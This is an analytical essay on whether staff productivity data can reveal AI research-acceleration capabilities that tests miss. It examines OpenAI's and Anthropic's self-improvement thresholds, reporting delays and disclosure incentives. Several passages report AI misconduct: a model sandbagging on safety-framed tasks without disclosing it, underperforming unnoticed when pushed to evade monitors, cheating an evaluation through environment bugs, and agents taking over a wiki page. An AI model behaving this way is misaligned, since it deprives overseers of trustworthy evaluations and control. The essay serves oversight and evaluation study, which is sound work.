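Staff may be slow to adopt a new model. If it triples the output of the people who use it, but only a tenth of the staff use it in the first month, average output rises by 20%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary growth.

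The company may also restrict the model, and is more likely to do so the more worrying the model is. Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. A one-day delay has little effect on a productivity figure, but the limits OpenAI put on Astra in August sharply reduced its use in some research within a week. If only a small, cleared team can use a model, it will hardly change a company-wide average.

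Scarce computing power can hide a model's capability even when everyone has access to the model. If agents can design ten times as many good experiments but the chips are already busy, the number of experiments run stays the same. The queue of waiting experiments would grow, though, so a company that tracked it would have some warning.

A narrow ability is harder to notice. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on the algorithms that matter most, and a new model makes only those 20 ten times as productive. Average output rises by only 18%, the median doesn't change, and a random sample of 18 researchers has about a 70% chance of including none of the 20. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said narrow abilities were unlikely to speed up its progress dramatically, and that it expected any strong enough to do so to be obvious to its staff. The 20 researchers would plausibly notice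 such an ability, but whether the people who decide about the threshold find out depends on whether anyone asks those 20.

The model itself can be a cause. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

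### How far a survey should change anyone's mind

A made-up example shows how much evidence a productivity reading provides. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its tests missed a capability, and then surveys its staff about how much AI speeds up their work. If the tests did miss a capability, the survey would give a high reading 90% of the time. But even if the tests were right, enthusiasm, low-value tasks and loosely worded questions would produce a high reading 60% of the time.

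Out of 1,000 such cases, the company would see:

| | High reading | Low reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability missed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Nothing missed | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The chance of a miss is 90/630, or 14%, after a high reading and 10/370, or about 3%, after a low one. A high reading changes the chance of a miss only slightly, because high readings are common whether or not there is a miss. A low reading is more useful because it cuts that chance to just over a quarter of what it was before.

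That reassurance depends on the 90% chance that a missed capability produces a high reading. Slow adoption, restricted access or scarce chips would reduce that chance. If it were 70%, a low reading would leave the chance of a miss at 30/390, or 8%, only slightly below the original 10%. A company should therefore find out who was using the model, and for what, before it treats a low reading as reassuring.

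A more specific sign would be much stronger evidence of a miss. Suppose the model's suggestions suddenly start to match researchers' good choices, which happens in 50% of misses but only 5% of other cases. Together with the high survey reading, this would raise the chance of a miss from 14% to about 63%, provided that the two signs share no other cause. A survey and a count of merged code would not combine in this way, because enthusiasm for a new tool can raise both.

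## How late the evidence arrives, and the rules that depend on it

Productivity data can reveal a missed capability only after people have worked with the model, and by then the company often has a better one. The delay matters more when it is longer or when models are improving faster. The companies' rules also rely on late evidence, because they depend partly on whether progress has sped up, which nobody can observe until it has happened.

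### Where the time goes

A published productivity figure comes at the end of five steps:

1. People get the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company published its assessment, while outside researchers usually have to wait for a release.
2. They change how they work. At OpenAI, the steep climb in the median researcher's spending on agents took several weeks in the summer of 2026.
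3. Enough work piles up to measure. METR's first trial needed about four months to collect 246 tasks, but a poll needs only a few weeks of experience.
4. Someone analyzes the records. METR's inquiry at Anthropic took 11 weeks.
5. Someone publishes the result, which for internal data requires the company's consent.

A company that reads its own telemetry can skip most of the last two steps. OpenAI could see within a week that its August restrictions had cut the computing power going to Astra-class models. But a company still has to wait for people to adopt a model and do some work with it, which might take a month or two.

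The public waits longer both for a study to start and for its results. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by late July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. An outside group repeating METR's first trial with Astra could not have started before then. If it took five months from the first task to the published result, as METR did, it would report in February 2027 at the earliest, more than six months after the model existed. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 by mid-November.

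### How old the results were when they appeared

We can express a delay as progress using METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/D) during a delay of d months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* puts the current doubling time at about 3.5 months. If we assume a slightly slower four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, during a five-month delay, so a two-hour horizon would become nearly five hours.

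The table applies the four-month figure to the main cases. It counts the delay from the oldest data in each result.

| Evidence | Data from | Published | Models measured | Best known model by then | Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | 5 months | 2.4× |
| Anthropic's staff survey | August 2025 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 months | 1.8× |
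| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Agents of late 2025 | Mythos Preview, inside Anthropic | 6 months | 2.8× |
| METR's survey | February–April 2026 | May 2026 | Public models of that spring | Mythos Preview | 3 months | 1.7× |
| Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026, in the system card | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 1 month | 1.2× |
| Anthropic's essay, code merged per engineer | April–June 2026 | June 2026 | Models up to Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 months | 1.4× |
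| OpenAI's agent hours overtaking human hours | June to mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, probably early GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1, inside OpenAI | Up to 3 months | 1.7× |

Companies rarely announce models they haven't released, so a company's best model may be better than the one listed in the "best known model" column. The column includes GPT-6.1 only because *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a blog post from about the time of Astra's release, mentioned that the model already existed.

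Apart from the Mythos Preview poll, every result described models that better ones had already overtaken. The delays have shortened, mostly because companies now publish their own telemetry, and OpenAI's latest figures were three weeks old when they came out. But the quickest results are also the weakest evidence. The poll collected impressions and OpenAI counted running time, while METR's randomized trials, the strongest design, had the longest delays.

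Anthropic's 2025 survey shows how a result can go out of date before it is published. More than half of the staff who replied in August said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Claude Code was taking about 20 actions before needing human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. If that trend continued, the number had reached about 30 when Anthropic published the survey in December. Anthropic warned readers that the models had improved since August.

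A fixed delay also costs more when progress speeds up, which is the situation that a search for missed capabilities is meant to catch. Suppose the time horizon grows in step with the pace of AI progress, so that a doubling of the pace halves the doubling time:

| Pace of progress | Time horizon doubles every | Growth over a three-week delay | Growth over a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 1.1× | 2.4× |
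| Twice as fast | 2 months | 1.3× | 5.7× |
| Five times as fast | 24 days | 1.8× | 76× |

A company working at that pace would probably hit some other limit before reaching 76×. The time horizon is also measured on fairly tidy software tasks, and doubling it does not make a model twice as useful for research. Even so, a five-month trial that is merely out of date at today's pace would be nearly worthless at five times that pace, though telemetry read inside the company would still be of some use.

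### OpenAI's fivefold trigger

OpenAI's lagging indicator is met only after the company has kept up five times its 2024 pace of progress for "several months". At that pace, six months would bring as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace, and three months as much as 15. With a new generation every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, the company would produce six or seven generations in six months before it had to stop under this indicator.

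*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* rounds the two and a half years up to about three, and calls that charitable because it assumes the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight and then stays there. If the pace instead climbed steadily from 1× to 5× over a year, that year would produce 36 months of progress at the old pace, and the six months at 5× would bring the total to five and a half years. The author also expects a company that reached 5× would soon reach 10× or 20×.

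The critic's second complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. When the critic wrote, the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, hacking and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. OpenAI partly fixed this in July 2026, when METR assessed GPT-5.6. In September, the self-improvement section of the GPT-6 Astra card again listed no outside evaluator.

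The third complaint, that nobody can measure the indicator, is the hardest to answer. OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", or explain how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent. The pace implied by its release dates depends heavily on what counts as a generation. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6 on July 9, GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 on November 17. If each of these is a new generation, the gaps of eight and eleven weeks suggest about 2.5 and 1.9 times the 2024 pace. If GPT-6.2 is only one generation beyond GPT-5.6, the gap is 19 weeks and the pace has hardly changed. Release gaps are a rough guide because companies work on several models at once.

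The 2024 baseline is uncertain too. The critic cites Epoch AI's estimate of how long pretraining methods take to become twice as efficient, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even if a company found that the time had fallen to exactly 1.6 months, the speedup could be anywhere from 2.8× to 8.9×. Pretraining efficiency is one of the field's better-measured trends, and much recent progress has come from later stages of training that researchers measure less well.

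This criticism has some support in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI says it tracks a danger only if it can measure the underlying capabilities. One reason it gives for tracking self-improvement separately is the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". Yet the lagging indicator requires OpenAI to track that acceleration.

### Whether to keep it as a backstop

The critic would rather halt development when METR's time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. An independent body would run the test. The critic concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that a company should commit to a concrete number in advance.

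That rule is clearer than OpenAI's and would probably take effect much earlier. But the number it depends on soon proved hard to measure. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, the model cheated unusually often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), METR did not consider the result a robust measurement. A rule that depends on a single number needs a plan for when testers can't measure that number reliably.

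The proposed rule is also a test, so it can miss a capability for the same reasons other tests do. OpenAI's lagging indicator is useful because it doesn't depend on tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without them noticing. A model that did this could pass for a weak researcher in a test, but it could hardly hide from the company that new generations were arriving every four weeks.

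The fivefold trigger is also hard to set off by accident. Enthusiastic staff can inflate survey results, and cheap tokens can inflate agent hours, but neither would produce a new generation every four weeks for half a year. Even a late halt would prevent some progress, because each further month at that pace adds another five months of progress.

OpenAI also intends the High level to serve as a warning before the trigger. By the time that level is reached, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level will require. A reply under the critique adds a political argument, suggesting that people will accept a future red line more easily than one that applies today.

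These reasons justify keeping the trigger but not relying on it. The High level helps only if OpenAI notices when a model reaches it, and the tests for that level can fail to detect this too. The halt is also weaker than it sounds because, as the critique points out, the framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, at a time when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

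A simple improvement would be to add earlier steps. For instance, OpenAI could start a formal review when a generation takes half as long as in 2024, and invite outsiders in when it takes a third as long. Neither step would require a halt, so the company could tolerate a few false alarms. Before adding either step, OpenAI would have to define what counts as a generation.

### Anthropic's "sustained" doubling

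Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so less progress accumulates before anyone can observe it than with a fivefold threshold. Six months at twice the old pace produce a year of progress, while six months at five times the old pace produce two and a half years. But in its system cards Anthropic asks whether the doubling is "sustained" and "AI-attributable", and checking each condition adds a delay. Checking whether it is sustained means waiting for more models, and checking whether it is attributable to AI means an inquiry like METR's, which still ended in a guess about AI's share.

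A doubling of the pace also takes longer to confirm than a fivefold speedup. Suppose a company releases models at a steady rate and fits a straight line to their scores. The uncertainty in the line's slope shrinks in proportion to 1/T^1.5, where T is the time since the pace changed. If the old pace is 1, a doubling is a change of 1 and a fivefold speedup is a change of 4, so the doubling takes 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times as long to confirm. If the doubling takes twelve months to confirm, the fivefold speedup takes a little under five.

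A company makes about 24 months of old-pace progress in twelve months at double speed, or in just under five months at five times the speed. So if the pace jumped straight to the threshold and the company required the same statistical confidence, the lower threshold would barely reduce the progress made before the evidence arrived. The lower threshold helps because a company normally reaches a twofold pace before a fivefold one, and can start asking questions then.

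The real case is similar to the example. If METR's 1.9× estimate for Anthropic is right, the company made about 23 months of progress in the twelve months from October 2025, and the data still weren't enough to tell whether the pace was above or below 2×.

Anthropic's written policy also counts an expected doubling, so the company doesn't have to wait for certainty. It could set a probability in advance, for example by treating the threshold as crossed once it thinks a doubling is more likely than not. The decision would then depend on a forecast, which is easy to skew. But Anthropic would have to defend a probability instead of its interpretation of "sustained", and outsiders could later check how accurate its forecasts had been.

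### What OpenAI's system cards rely on

OpenAI defines its High level by how much a model helps researchers. Its published assessments in the summer of 2026 relied on tests rather than the natural check, which would be to measure how much more researchers get done.

The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 introduced a new set of five. OpenAI had dropped two older tests because models were approaching the top score on one and the other contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. The new tests cover:

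- finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix (six of the tasks concern misaligned behavior or faulty training environments)
- writing fast kernels for hardware that OpenAI designed
- speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip
- improving an open-source model through further training within five hours
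- solving 72 machine-learning competition problems

These are closer to real research than most benchmarks, and the first is arguably the closest. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved 32 of the 41 debugging tasks (78%). That was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of the High level, though the card doesn't give that score.

Neither card uses agent hours, spending or experiment counts in its self-improvement assessment. Lateness can't explain this for Astra, because OpenAI's usage figures ran to mid-August and the card came out on September 3, three days before OpenAI published the figures. A better reason to omit them is that activity counts don't show whether an agent is as useful as the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition. Still, OpenAI could have explained in the card whether the figures were consistent with the test results. Anthropic did something similar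 in July, when it cited its staff's use of Opus 5 as evidence about the model.

Two and a half months later, OpenAI rated a model at the High level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level that it is "deploying externally", while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol falls short. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier, and anyone investigating a missed capability would need to know when.

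OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that the company used to assess the High level from "additional informational assessments". This division is sensible because it shows readers which evidence counted. However, a company could also publish usage data in the second group without ever letting them change a rating.

OpenAI's agents began to run for more hours than its researchers worked sometime between June and mid-August, three to five months before the High rating. The usage data may not have been an early sign of something the tests failed to detect, because the models in use then were different and agent hours are a loose guide to ability. OpenAI could find out by running November's assessments on the models its staff had in the summer. If one of them reached the High level, the usage data was an early sign that the tests had failed to detect it. Running the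 assessments would cost little compared with training a model, and the result would be useful either way.

### Who outside sees the data

METR's inquiry at Anthropic has given it the best outside view so far, although the public can read only part of the evidence. METR's access at OpenAI was narrower. OpenAI reports that the time horizon for GPT-5.6 was unreliable, so METR relied on other evaluation results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared. METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment addresses the Critical level, which is a much higher bar than High, but it doesn't show how much the model was speeding up OpenAI's staff.

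Outside testing of hacking ability is more developed. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of challenges. The model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can run these tests with access to the model alone, but productivity data exist only inside the company, so model access can't replace them.

An evaluator who relies on a company's reports can consider only what the company shares. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that evidence had emerged days earlier that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Nothing connects that incident with METR's assessment, but it gives outside evaluators a reason to ask for direct access to records instead of the company's selection of them.

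### Reasons to report high or low

A company that sells AI agents benefits from showing that they transform its own work. OpenAI used its 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what its customers can do with better models. Kahn's article then restated the figure, which measures running time, as "more than three days of research output" for every day of human work, a claim OpenAI had not made. Public targets add to the incentive. OpenAI had set itself a deadline of September 2026 for its automated "research intern", and that month it reported, by its own measurements, that it had met it.

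Safety rules, however, give companies a reason to understate how much AI speeds up their research, because a higher rating brings stricter requirements. Admitting that AI is doubling the pace of progress also invites regulation, and competitors may learn something about a company's methods from exact figures.

A company can respond to both pressures without writing anything false. Within four days in September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below the High level and announced that it had its research intern. Both statements can be true, because an intern who needs supervision is worth less than a mid-career engineer. But the company chose one measure for the safety assessment and another for the announcement, so readers of one would get a different impression of the model than readers of the other.

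Findings that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. One example is OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting. Another is OpenAI's report in the September post that people had to step in on more than half of its agents' successful long tasks, a result that does not help sell those agents. Anthropic's repeated finding that it is just under its threshold is less persuasive, because a company that wants to avoid stricter rules would welcome that result.

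### Whether any law requires disclosure

No law appears to require AI companies to publish these figures. OpenAI argued in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI, and promised to continue "even without such a requirement". It kept the right to change its approach as its measurements improve and to protect confidential information. A company can therefore stop publishing an awkward figure, and readers would find it hard to tell whether it was hiding the figure or had improved its method.

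Securities law comes closest to requiring disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about material risks, and Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing included the warning about its threshold, but not the data behind it.

According to Kahn, OpenAI's Pachocki favors making the companies' safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. This would address self-certification but not the vague wording. An auditor can't enforce a limit on "generational improvement" until someone defines the term, and a company with a legal duty to stop would have a strong reason to prefer a loose definition.

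A duty to publish could be simpler. A law might require each company to report a few fixed measures every month, such as agent hours alongside human hours, the share of long tasks that need human help, and the date staff first got each model. This would mainly shorten analysis and publication, which took more than three months for Anthropic's 2025 survey. It would also stop companies from choosing which months to report. It could not make people adopt a model sooner or shorten the time work takes to accumulate.
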